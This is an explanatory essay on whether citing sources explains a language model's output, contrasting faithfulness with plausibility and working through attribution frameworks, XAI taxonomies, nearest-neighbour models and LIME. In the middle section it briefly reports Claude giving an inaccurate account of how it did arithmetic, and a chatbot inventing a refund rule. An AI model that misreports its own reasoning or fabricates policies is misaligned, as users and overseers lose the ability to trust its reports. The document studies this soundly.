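# Post-hoc explainability versus traceability: does pointing an AI output to its sources explain the model?

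## What is the difference between explaining a model and tracing its output to sources?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable reasons for what a system produces. Source attribution instead links a particular output, or part of it, to particular documents, as a chatbot does when it prints links beside an answer. The two developed largely in separate research communities, but products that show sources bring them together, and some practitioners now hold that explainability and traceability are the same thing for language models.

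In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks "What is the diameter of the Moon?" and a model that answers "3,475 kilometres". Suppose the chatbot also adds a link to a web page that gives the same figure. The user now knows where to check the answer, but cannot tell from the link alone why the model produced it. That depends on how the page and the answer came to be connected.

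### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats the probability of the whole output as a product with one factor for each token. Written out, the product is

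$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

and each factor depends on the prompt and on every token that came before. The word "kilometres" in the Moon answer therefore depends on the question and also on the "3,475" just before it.

Those probabilities come from the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, when developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts that text better. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, reports that one web dataset holds up to 15 trillion tokens and that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, such as the user's question and any accompanying documents.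 A model can produce the Moon's diameter from its weights alone, which researchers call parametric memory, from a passage in the context that states the figure, or from a mixture of both.

People call such models opaque because nobody writes the rules by which the weights turn a question into an answer. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn lie in billions of computations per word and are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Searching the weights for a particular fact does not help much. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that no single parameter encodes a fact and that recall arises from patterns spread across the network. The network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer,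 are no easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as lists of raw numbers, "opaque to a human reader".

Researchers can understand parts of what happens inside a model, but two leading laboratories have stepped back from trying to understand all of it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards narrower practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey also noted that newer models do more of their problem-solving internally rather than in their written reasoning, so someone who reads only a model's text may now learn less about how it works than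 before.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes a model's context without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents for similar passages and adds the best matches to the context alongside the question. For the Moon question, it might fetch three paragraphs from an astronomy site. The model can then draw on documents that are private or newer than its training data, and the system has specific passages to cite. But the model still processes those passages through the same opaque network as everything else. Brink and colleagues point out that retrieval exposes evidence to the model but cannot guarantee that the model uses it.

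### Where the source can lie

The user sees the same link in three different cases. The page behind the bracketed 1 might have been in the context when the model answered. It might have been a training document, which could have helped shape the weights months or years earlier. Or it might have played no part in the answer, because the software searched the web for "3,475 kilometres" after the model had finished and attached a page that matched.

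Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish attribution that preserves provenance, as RAG does when it keeps the passages it supplied, from attribution that infers provenance by looking for justifying sources afterwards. They write that methods that search afterwards "simulate" tracing results to sources rather than genuinely doing so, which is a fair description. But they overstate the case for RAG when they suggest that an answer is naturally attributable to a passage because the system supplied it as context. Supplying a passage proves only that it was available to the model. A model with the Moon's diameter in its weights, for example, could have produced the same figure without the passage.

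Training documents are harder to recover, since a model's weights carry no links back to the text that shaped them. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, offer a notation that shows what a full account would have to include. They write the probability of an output $y$ as

$$P(y \mid x, E, M, T, \theta)$$

with $x$ the user's input, $E$ the external context, $M$ the model, $T$ the training data and $\theta$ the weights. A retrieved passage belongs to $E$ and a training document to $T$. A page that the software found after the model had answered appears nowhere in the expression, so it cannot have changed the probability of the answer, however well it backs the answer up.

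### Support, cause and general workings

Someone who asks for an explanation of the Moon answer may want to know whether the figure has support, what caused the model to produce it, or how the model works in general.

An answer is supported if a document backs it up, and a reader can check this without knowing anything about the model. Support is often what the reader needs most. Brink and colleagues cite the Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a nonexistent refund rule for bereavement fares. The airline was later held liable for the mistake. A customer could have caught the error by comparing the reply with the airline's written policy, but the comparison would not have shown why the model made it. An answer can also be fully supported and still wrong, as when the linked page misprints the diameter as 4,375 kilometres and the model repeats the misprint.

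Finding the cause of an output requires asking what the model would have produced under different conditions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives the example of a user who suggests an answer to the model. The model's agreement independently corroborates the answer if the model would have given it anyway, but adds no evidence if the model gives it only because the user did. The same reasoning applies to a retrieved passage. The Moon's diameter is in so many books and web pages that a large model would very probably produce it without a retrieved passage, so a source can fully support the answer and still make little difference to it.

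Asking what caused a single answer can mean several things, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into French. When the model reaches the final word of "Le chien est noir", the French words already written do much to predict it, while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. Each correctly answers a different question about what caused the word. Nguyen tested how much this matters with a feature attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. On 120 factual questions put to one small open model, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the user's question 25%. These scores explain the choice of each token given everything before it, not how the question shaped the whole answer, so they don't show that the question hardly mattered.

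A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour as a whole. In one example of a local explanation, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Inside the network, they found activity representing that Dallas is in Texas, followed by activity representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. To check that the model depended on this intermediate step, identifying Texas, they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

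That explanation does not involve any document. A web page stating that Austin is the capital of Texas would support the answer but would not show the step through Texas. But Anthropic says its method for producing the internal account captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of some tens of words. The account also covers only one question, so how the same model writes verse or declines a request needs separate study. The two laboratories no longer treat a global account, which would explain everything at once, as their main goal. A source beside an answer could at best contribute to a local explanation of that answer.

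### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for strictly separating plausibility from faithfulness, two terms from earlier research. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

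Anthropic found that Claude can give a plausible explanation of simple addition that does not match its computation. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's real reasoning may be worse off than one with no explanation, because the mistake carries legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. The ratings measure plausibility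 instead, because if the raters understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, nobody would need the explanation.

Explanations that help users perform better are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the system worked.

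A recent critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), argues that evidence for an explanation must come from a check that could refute it. In practice, this means deriving predictions from the explanation and comparing them with what the model does when researchers intervene. Swapping Texas for California was such a check, since the output might have stayed at "Austin". Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to fail some of these checks, because explanations simplify. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring that degree as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

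The same standard applies to a source offered as an explanation. A link to a space agency's website makes the Moon answer very plausible, and justifiably so if the page gives the figure of 3,475 kilometres. A reader can test the answer by checking the page. Testing the link as an account of the model's process requires finding out whether the page influenced the model, which is the question of citation faithfulness.

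### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues noticed that researchers were using the single word "attribution" both for finding documents that support an output and for finding training documents that influenced it. They proposed a common notation. Let $z$ be a piece of output that needs a source, in this case the figure "3,475 kilometres" as an answer to the question about the Moon, and let $s$ be a candidate source from some collection $D$. An evaluator $v(z, s)$ is a function that scores how well $s$ serves as an attribution for $z$. With $Z$ the set of all such pieces and $\alpha$ a chosen cutoff, the attributions are the pairs that score high enough:

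$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z, s) \mid z \in Z,\ s \in D,\ v(z, s) \geq \alpha\}$$

The choice of $v$ determines the kind of attribution. For corroborative attribution, $v$ equals 1 if the source supports the output and 0 otherwise. The test for support can be strict or loose. A page that gives the diameter as 3,475,000 metres fails a test that requires the same words but passes one that requires only that the answer follow logically from the page. The function does not depend on the model. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same set of sources would apply if a different model had produced the same output, and one could add that it would also apply if a person had typed the figure from memory.

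For contributive attribution, the evaluator does depend on the model. It compares the actual model with a hypothetical one trained on the same data without the source $s$. One version measures the change in the model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the answer. Worledge and colleagues preferred to add a version that compares the meaning of the answers. Under this version, $s$ contributed if the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometres", because that answer no longer makes the specific claim. The source did not contribute if that model would answer "3,475,000 metres", because that is the same claim in other units.

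Their formal definition covers only training documents. In an appendix, they extend the idea to the context by considering what the model would have produced without a given passage. Brink and colleagues use the term more broadly still, to include classifying whether an answer came mainly from context or from parametric memory. All these uses concern what shaped the output, whether or not the source supports it.

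Worledge and colleagues use this framework to argue that methods for generating citations do not explain model behaviour. Checking a fact against an outside collection, they say, does little to show why the model produced it, and if the fact is false, the citation gives developers little help in correcting the model. Their argument rests on what these methods are designed to do, not on an experiment. It is persuasive for corroborative attribution, because a function that leaves out the model cannot describe the model. It is weaker for RAG, because a passage in the context may have caused the answer, and researchers can test this by removing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

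Contributive attribution has the opposite weakness, because methods that estimate influence sometimes pick out training documents whose content is unrelated to the output. Such a document would not help anyone verify the Moon's diameter. Some tasks need both kinds of attribution. To show that a model has memorised a text, for instance, Worledge and colleagues require the output to match a training document exactly and the document to have strongly influenced the output.

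### Provenance, traceability and transparency

Product descriptions and regulations tend to use broader words than "attribution". *Tracing the Data Trail* defines provenance as the record of where data came from and how it was created, and lineage as the record of how the data changed afterwards, though people often mistake the two for synonyms. For the Moon page, provenance covers who published it and when, and lineage covers its later revisions. Traceability means being able to link source data to generated outputs. Transparency means that outsiders can see the model's weights, any filters on its inputs and outputs, and its documentation.

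Hohensinner and colleagues do not keep strictly to these meanings, and elsewhere in their survey traceability also covers the model's inner workings, down to its layers and circuits. Pang and colleagues use "sourcing" just as broadly, for four kinds of work: identifying which model wrote a text, tracing training data, tracing external data, and studying a model's internal components. A supplier who promises traceability could therefore mean a link to a source or an analysis of the model's internals. "Transparent" is ambiguous too. Hohensinner and colleagues apply it to models whose weights are public, but publishing a trillion numbers does not enable anyone to follow them, so such a model can still be opaque in the sense that matters for explanation.

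Traceability, in its narrower and more useful sense, is the ability to link an output to the data, documents and processing steps behind it. A well-kept RAG system can provide much of this. Its logs can record the question about the Moon, the passages the search returned, the model version and the answer, each with a timestamp. An auditor could then reconstruct the whole sequence except for what happened inside the network between receiving the passages and producing the answer.

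## How did Arrieta and colleagues classify explainable AI, and where do sources fit?

A RAG system's logs don't record what happens inside the network, and the field of explainable AI tries to fill that gap. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications in the field and sorted them into two taxonomies. Their survey was published in a journal in 2020 and has 9,856 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. They wrote before chatbots with citations were common, and mostly about models that classify cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Still, if a citation is an explanation, it should fit somewhere in their taxonomies.

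### A definition built around an audience

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from a definition that Gunning wrote for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which explainable AI lets people understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. They considered this definition incomplete because people also want explanations for other reasons, such as checking that a model is fair. Their own definition adds an audience to a dictionary definition of "explanation". They call an AI system explainable if the reasons or details it gives make its workings "clear or easy to understand" for that audience.

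An explanation that is clear to one person can be useless to another, so the audience matters. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability, is among the simplest models in the survey, yet non-experts may need charts to follow it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study of how to present such results, in which users estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when they saw probabilities and 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as "3 in 100 people".

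The definition requires an account to be clear but does not require it to be true, so a system could meet it with a clear but false account of how it works. The survey's list of terms includes a stricter requirement, based on an earlier view of an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker. The explanation must be both "an accurate proxy of the decision maker" and comprehensible to humans. An accurate proxy, or stand-in, lets a person work out what the model would do without running it. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and it is a more useful test for a citation than clarity alone.

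### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

The survey's main distinction is between transparent models, which people can understand without a separate explanation, and post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that people cannot understand. This distinction comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which associated transparency with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?"

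Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. A decision tree that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than £30,000 and owes less than £10,000 is an easy case. A model is decomposable if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation, even if the whole is too big to hold in mind. Generalised additive models are a good example, and Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give their formula as

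$$F(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is a starting score and each $f_i$ is a curve for one input $x_i$. A lender with 60 inputs would have 60 curves, and could read from the debt curve exactly how much a given debt adds to or subtracts from the score. Finally, a model is algorithmically transparent if people can understand its procedure, though perhaps only with mathematical tools. A tree with thousands of branches and complicated inputs might meet only this standard.

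Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. They count six model families as transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, generalised additive models and Bayesian models, which represent probabilistic links between variables such as diseases and symptoms. In their summary table, they mark post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for these families, which is in tension with their remark that non-experts may need help with logistic regression.

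Arrieta and colleagues classified tree ensembles, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network (multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent) as opaque. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many decision trees, so combining enough transparent models can produce an opaque one. A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary in a space that may have very many dimensions. Large language models are neural networks, so they also belong in the opaque group, although the transformer, the design most of them use, appears only briefly in the survey, in connection with music and image captions.

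Arrieta and colleagues list six post-hoc techniques for opaque models. Suppose that an opaque model refuses someone a loan. A text explanation might be a sentence from a second program, such as "refused because of high debt". A visual explanation might be a chart of how the model's score falls as debt rises. A local explanation describes how the model behaves only for applicants much like this one. An explanation by example shows past applicants related to the result. An explanation by simplification replaces the opaque model with a simpler one trained to imitate it, such as a small decision tree. The techniques can overlap. For example, LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model around a single prediction, so it is both local and a simplification.

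Feature relevance, the remaining technique, gives each input a score for its effect on the output. In an example from Herrera's *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a credit score of 580 contributes −0.35 to a loan decision, an income of $25,000 contributes −0.25, existing debt contributes −0.15 and length of employment contributes +0.10. The applicant can see that the credit score counted most against the application.

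Lipton had already described text, visual, local and example-based explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues added simplification and feature relevance, and they also changed Lipton's account of transparency. For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerned the training algorithm, for example whether one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. In the later survey, it also covers how a trained model gets from an input to an output. The survey also nests the levels of transparency, which Lipton did not. Lipton thought that choosing between linear models and deep networks often meant trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because a linear model may need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as a network that reads raw ones. That trade would make little sense if the levels were strictly nested, because no model could then be decomposable without being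 algorithmically transparent.

Lipton was also more skeptical of simple models, arguing that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even weights that are easy to read can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs include old age or a weak immune system.

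### The separate taxonomy for deep learning

Because so much research concerned deep neural networks, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues added another taxonomy for them, which extends work by Gilpin and colleagues. It distinguishes explanations of processing (why a particular input leads to a particular output) from explanations of representation (what information the network contains). It also covers networks designed to be easier to interpret, and hybrids of opaque and transparent models. The survey compares processing to the execution trace of an ordinary program and representation to the program's data structures, both of which a programmer might inspect to find a fault.

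Anthropic's study of the Dallas question involved both, since the researchers found a representation of Texas and then showed what it did in the processing. In this comparison, a retrieved page would be more like an input file. A programmer looking for a fault would want to know which file the program opened, but would still need the execution trace to learn what the program did with it.

### When pointing to stored cases explains the output

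Pointing to records is a real explanation for one of the transparent models, k-nearest neighbours. The program stores past cases, finds the $k$ most similar to a new case, and gives the new case the most common label among them.

Take an invented lender that sets $k = 3$ and considers only income and debt, both in thousands of pounds. The distance between an applicant and a past borrower is

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{difference in income})^2 + (\text{difference in debt})^2}$$

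A new applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The lender has five past borrowers on file:

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 14 | 5 | Repaid |
| B | 34 | 18 | 10 | Defaulted |
| C | 52 | 5 | 13 | Repaid |
| D | 25 | 18 | 17 | Defaulted |
| E | 60 | 31 | 29 | Repaid |

The three nearest are A, B and C. Two repaid and one defaulted, so the program approves the loan by two votes to one.

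If the lender deletes A, D joins B and C as the nearest three. Two of them defaulted, so the program refuses the same applicant. If the lender deletes B instead, the nearest three are A, C and D, and the program still approves the loan. Deleting E changes nothing, because E was not among the nearest three. The lender can also vary $k$. With $k = 5$, all five borrowers vote, and the program approves the loan by three to two.

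So "because of A, B and C" is a good explanation of why the program approved the loan. Those records determined the result, and anyone can calculate what would happen without them. But the list of borrowers explains very little without the distance formula and the voting rule. It also explains only the program's decision. If a clerk recorded A as having repaid when A had defaulted, A's record would still help explain the approval, even though the approval rests on a mistake.

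Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that this method resembles the way people decide from experience of similar cases, but warn that its transparency depends on the number of neighbours, the inputs and the measure of distance. The 2020 review *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* gives it only as an example of algorithmic transparency, because its procedure is clear. The lender's program is fully simulatable with two inputs and three neighbours. If it used thousands of inputs, or a distance computed by a neural network, a person could follow the vote without understanding why the program treats two cases as similar.

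Language models can work partly in this way. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, which looks up training examples at the moment it produces text. For each position in a large body of text, the system stores the network's internal representation of everything up to that point, together with the token that came next. To continue a new text, it finds stored positions with similar representations and turns their next tokens into a set of probabilities. As *MLP Memory* (2025) sets out the formula, the system then mixes these with the network's own prediction:

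$$p(w \mid c) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid c) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the neighbours' share. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.25, that the neighbours give "kilometres" a probability of 0.8 and that the network gives it 0.4. The mixture is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The neighbours supply 0.2 of that 0.5, and an engineer could list the stored passages behind it. The remaining 0.3 comes from the opaque network, which also determines which passages count as similar in the first place.

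*MLP Memory* replaces the stored text with another neural network, trained to imitate the results of the lookup, because so many entries take up a lot of space and are slow to search. The new system makes predictions like those based on the neighbours but, like an ordinary language model, it has no neighbours to point to.

### A citation against the six techniques

If a chatbot answers "3,475 kilometres" and links to an astronomy page, the link is not a text explanation, because the page describes the Moon and not the model's reasons. If the chatbot added "I took this figure from the linked page", that sentence would be a text explanation, and someone would have to check whether it was true. Highlighting the figure on the page wouldn't make the link a visual explanation, because the highlight only shows a reader where to look and a visual explanation has to show something about the model's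 behaviour.

Explanation by simplification needs a simpler system that imitates the model, which a web page cannot do because it cannot answer questions. One could take the citation to imply a very simple model in which the chatbot repeats whatever the page contains. A researcher could test this hypothesis by changing the figure on the page and asking again, but the link alone gives no evidence for or against it.

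A citation is as narrow in scope as a local explanation, but a local explanation must also describe the model's behaviour. Feature relevance is a closer fit in a RAG system, because the retrieved passage is part of the model's input and a method could score its effect on the answer. Without such a score, a link shows only that the system attached the page.

Sources fit best under explanation by example. Arrieta and colleagues define this as extracting data examples that "relate to the result", and an astronomy page that gives the Moon's diameter does relate to an answer about the Moon's diameter. But they also require that the examples help people understand the model, and say that the examples should capture relationships the model has found. Lipton described one way to do this. A developer passes a case through a trained network, records the values in its hidden layers and looks for training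 cases with similar values. The explanation might be that the model classified a tumour as malignant because it represents that tumour much like certain others.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a related design that pairs a neural network with a k-nearest-neighbours "twin". The twin uses the network's own feature weights to retrieve similar cases, which serve to explain the network's prediction. These cases depend on the model, so the twin would retrieve different ones if the network had learned something different. The astronomy page may not depend on the model in this way, because a search engine can select it by its own measure of similarity and could select the same page for any other language model that gave the same answer.

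Even examples that come from the network itself did not necessarily cause its output. The lender's program decides by the votes of A, B and C, but a network takes no vote among the tumours that resemble a new one in its hidden layers. Those tumours show which cases the network treats as similar, which is informative but weaker than showing what produced the output. It would be unfair to hold citations to the standard of k-nearest neighbours without holding other explanations by example to it too.

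Examples chosen for their influence on the model can also explain it poorly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied systems that estimate how much each training example contributed to an output and show a user the top few. They trained three small open models on a set of instructions and drew on about 86,600 of the training examples to explain 1,000 test cases. Their score measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples (the changes to the model's weights that training on each one would produce) can be combined to reproduce the gradient of the test case. By this measure, common ways of choosing examples often did worse than choosing at random. The most influential examples tend to be outliers that affect many outputs, and several of them may carry the same information. A method that also considered how well the chosen examples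 represented the rest scored better. Schoenegger and Roth did not test whether any of the selections helped people.

A citation in an ordinary RAG system is less well supported as an explanation than any of these. The model had access to the retrieved page, as the lender's program had access to the neighbours, but no known rule connects the page to the answer. The model also has its parametric memory, whereas the lender's program has only its stored cases. By the survey's stricter requirement, a citation is comprehensible but has not been shown to be an accurate proxy for the model. Reading the astronomy page would not help anyone predict how the model would answer a question that the page does not cover.

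The citation can still serve goals that researchers pursue through explainability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine, including informativeness, which covers giving users information about the problem they are trying to solve. A link does that well. Lipton likewise thought that a diagnosis model could help a doctor by pointing to similar cases, even if this shed no light on how the model worked. A link may also increase trust, another of the nine goals, but their survey is clear that trusting a model does not make it explainable.

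Lipton gave a human example of reasons that fit a decision without having caused it. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality", but journalists and social scientists found that these reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Even if an applicant had shown leadership, that might not be why the officers decided as they did. Similarly, a page can support a chatbot's answer but be a poor guide to how the chatbot reached it.

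### Training data, provenance and traceability in the survey

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues devote one sentence to influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affected a prediction. They describe the method as a way to trace a prediction back to the training data, which is the closest the survey comes to source attribution. They classify it under feature relevance, but explanation by example would fit their own definitions better, because a training example is not a feature of the input.

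Neither taxonomy has a category for provenance or traceability, and the survey does not discuss either separately. The closest material is in its later chapters, on data science and accountability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that others can reproduce a data science result only if they know how the original team collected, cleaned, modelled and analysed the data. On accountability, they follow European Commission guidelines that call for auditors to assess a system's algorithms, data and design processes. They write that explainability can contribute to such audits by helping regulators and others understand the system, but they never suggest that an audit trail is itself an explanation.

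Arrieta and colleagues do not say that a link to a source is an explanation, so their survey does not support vendors who cite it for that claim. Reading the survey as a rejection of source attribution would also be a stretch, because it predates most of the products at issue and its definition of explainable AI is broad enough to leave room for argument.

### How later surveys revised the scheme

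Researchers have continued to produce many taxonomies. Two years after the survey first appeared, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) drew on more than 50 other surveys to build a unified one in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The basic terms remain unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three levels, but it calls interpretability ill-defined and says that inherently interpretable models differ widely. It limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, which supports Lipton's point that no type of model is transparent at every size.

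Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, object to the goal of opening the "black box", which guided much of this work. They argue that this is less and less possible with large language models, especially for users who are not AI experts. They want the field to consider what people need to understand around the model as well as inside it. This gives sources a larger role, but knowing more about a model's surroundings does not replace an accurate account of the model when someone asks for one.

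Surveys of language models have reorganised the field in several ways. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the type of transformer they apply to, which helps someone choose a tool but does little to clarify what counts as an explanation. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) keeps the older division between inherent and post-hoc methods and notes that the latter often lack faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the subject into the effects of input features, the knowledge inside the model and the role of training samples. This gives training data its own branch, whereas the 2020 survey gave it one sentence under feature relevance.

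Explainability research now also covers retrieved documents. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explainability has to deal with "retrieval provenance", along with models' accounts of their own reasoning and models' sensitivity to prompt wording. Including provenance does not settle what it explains, and the newer literature uses some important words in more than one way.

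Herrera, the last author of the 2020 survey, keeps its definition of explainable AI and adds four dimensions for language models. Two are faithfulness and plausibility, defined much as Jacovi and Goldberg define them. The others are truthfulness, which is accuracy about the world or a source, and contrastivity, which is how well an explanation shows why the model gave one output and not another. By these definitions, the Moon link helps a reader check truthfulness, not faithfulness. But Herrera also says that, in tasks such as summarisation and question answering, faithfulness can refer to the match between an output and its source. An answer that accurately repeats a retrieved page is faithful in this second sense, whether or not the page shows how the model produced the answer.

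Herrera's discussion of audiences better supports traceability. According to Herrera, regulators need auditable records, such as logs of a model's inputs, more than fluent explanations. A regulator could learn from a log whether a bank's system consulted the correct policy, but not why the model refused a customer after reading it.

The word "explanation" is ambiguous in the same way. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) treats sourced answers as a problem for explainable AI and requires explanations to be traceable to an explicit source. It tests six language models on 90 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with three programming textbooks as the sources, and adds a study with more than 150 users. The models' explanations are about programming, and source faithfulness measures how closely they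 follow the textbooks, so a model could score perfectly without anyone knowing how it reached its answers.

Gao and colleagues' revision is the most useful for judging citations. They call a method intrinsic, rather than post-hoc, if its interpretable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that modifying them directly changes the output. The lender's stored cases are intrinsic by this definition, since deleting A turned an approval into a refusal. A page that software finds after the chatbot has answered is post-hoc. A page retrieved beforehand is harder to classify because it is an input to the computation, but changing it may not alter the answer, and the network that processes it remains opaque.

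Gao and colleagues also survey a design with a similar difficulty. A concept bottleneck model first turns its input into concepts that people understand, such as "high debt", then predicts from those concepts alone. Because this can discard useful information, some developers add a side channel that carries other information around the bottleneck. This improves performance, but the concepts no longer fully account for the prediction. Gao and colleagues accept these hybrids as intrinsic designs that lose some fidelity, and note that developers can train them to rely on the concepts as much as possible. In a RAG system, parametric memory is a side channel around the retrieved documents, since the model can produce an entire answer from it without using them.

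## Do post-hoc explanations explain an opaque model?

It is fair to ask how well the established post-hoc methods explain a model before faulting citations for omitting parametric memory. LIME is a good test case because it is simple enough to work through by hand and critics of post-hoc explanation often target it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classified it as both a local explanation and a simplification.

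### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier's predictions without looking inside it. To explain one prediction, the program:

1. describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image;
2. makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random;
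3. runs the model on every copy and records its scores;
4. fits a simple model to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The simple model is called a surrogate. It is usually a linear formula with only a few terms, and the weights in that formula are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, LIME might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME picks the surrogate that makes this sum as small as possible:

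$$\text{misfit}(f, g, \pi_x) + \text{complexity}(g)$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $g$ is the surrogate, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies closer to the input $x$. The misfit measures how badly the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies, and the complexity term penalises surrogates that are hard to read.

Take an invented filter that scores emails for fraud between 0 and 1. An email contains the words "urgent" and "transfer", and the filter gives it 0.9. LIME deletes one word, the other, or both, and the score is 0.2 each time. Let $a$ be 1 if "urgent" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $b$ do the same for "transfer". If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit is

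$$g = 0.025 + 0.35a + 0.35b$$

The weight on "urgent" is the average score with the word, (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55, minus the average score without it, 0.2. The same calculation gives the weight on "transfer".

| "urgent" | "transfer" | Filter's score | Surrogate's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| present | absent | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| absent | present | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
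| present | present | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.175 |

The surrogate misses every score by 0.175. It shows that both words matter equally, but not that the filter requires both to be present. Someone who trusted the explanation would expect deleting "urgent" to remove half of the email's excess score, when it would actually remove all of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They noted that LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits and show the user the result. In this example, the surrogate accounts for two thirds of the variation in the filter's scores, which is a useful warning. A developer could then try another kind of surrogate, such as the formula $0.2 + 0.7ab$ or a small decision tree, either of which can match all four scores exactly. Finding such a surrogate is harder for a real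 email, because 100 different words make 4,950 pairs.

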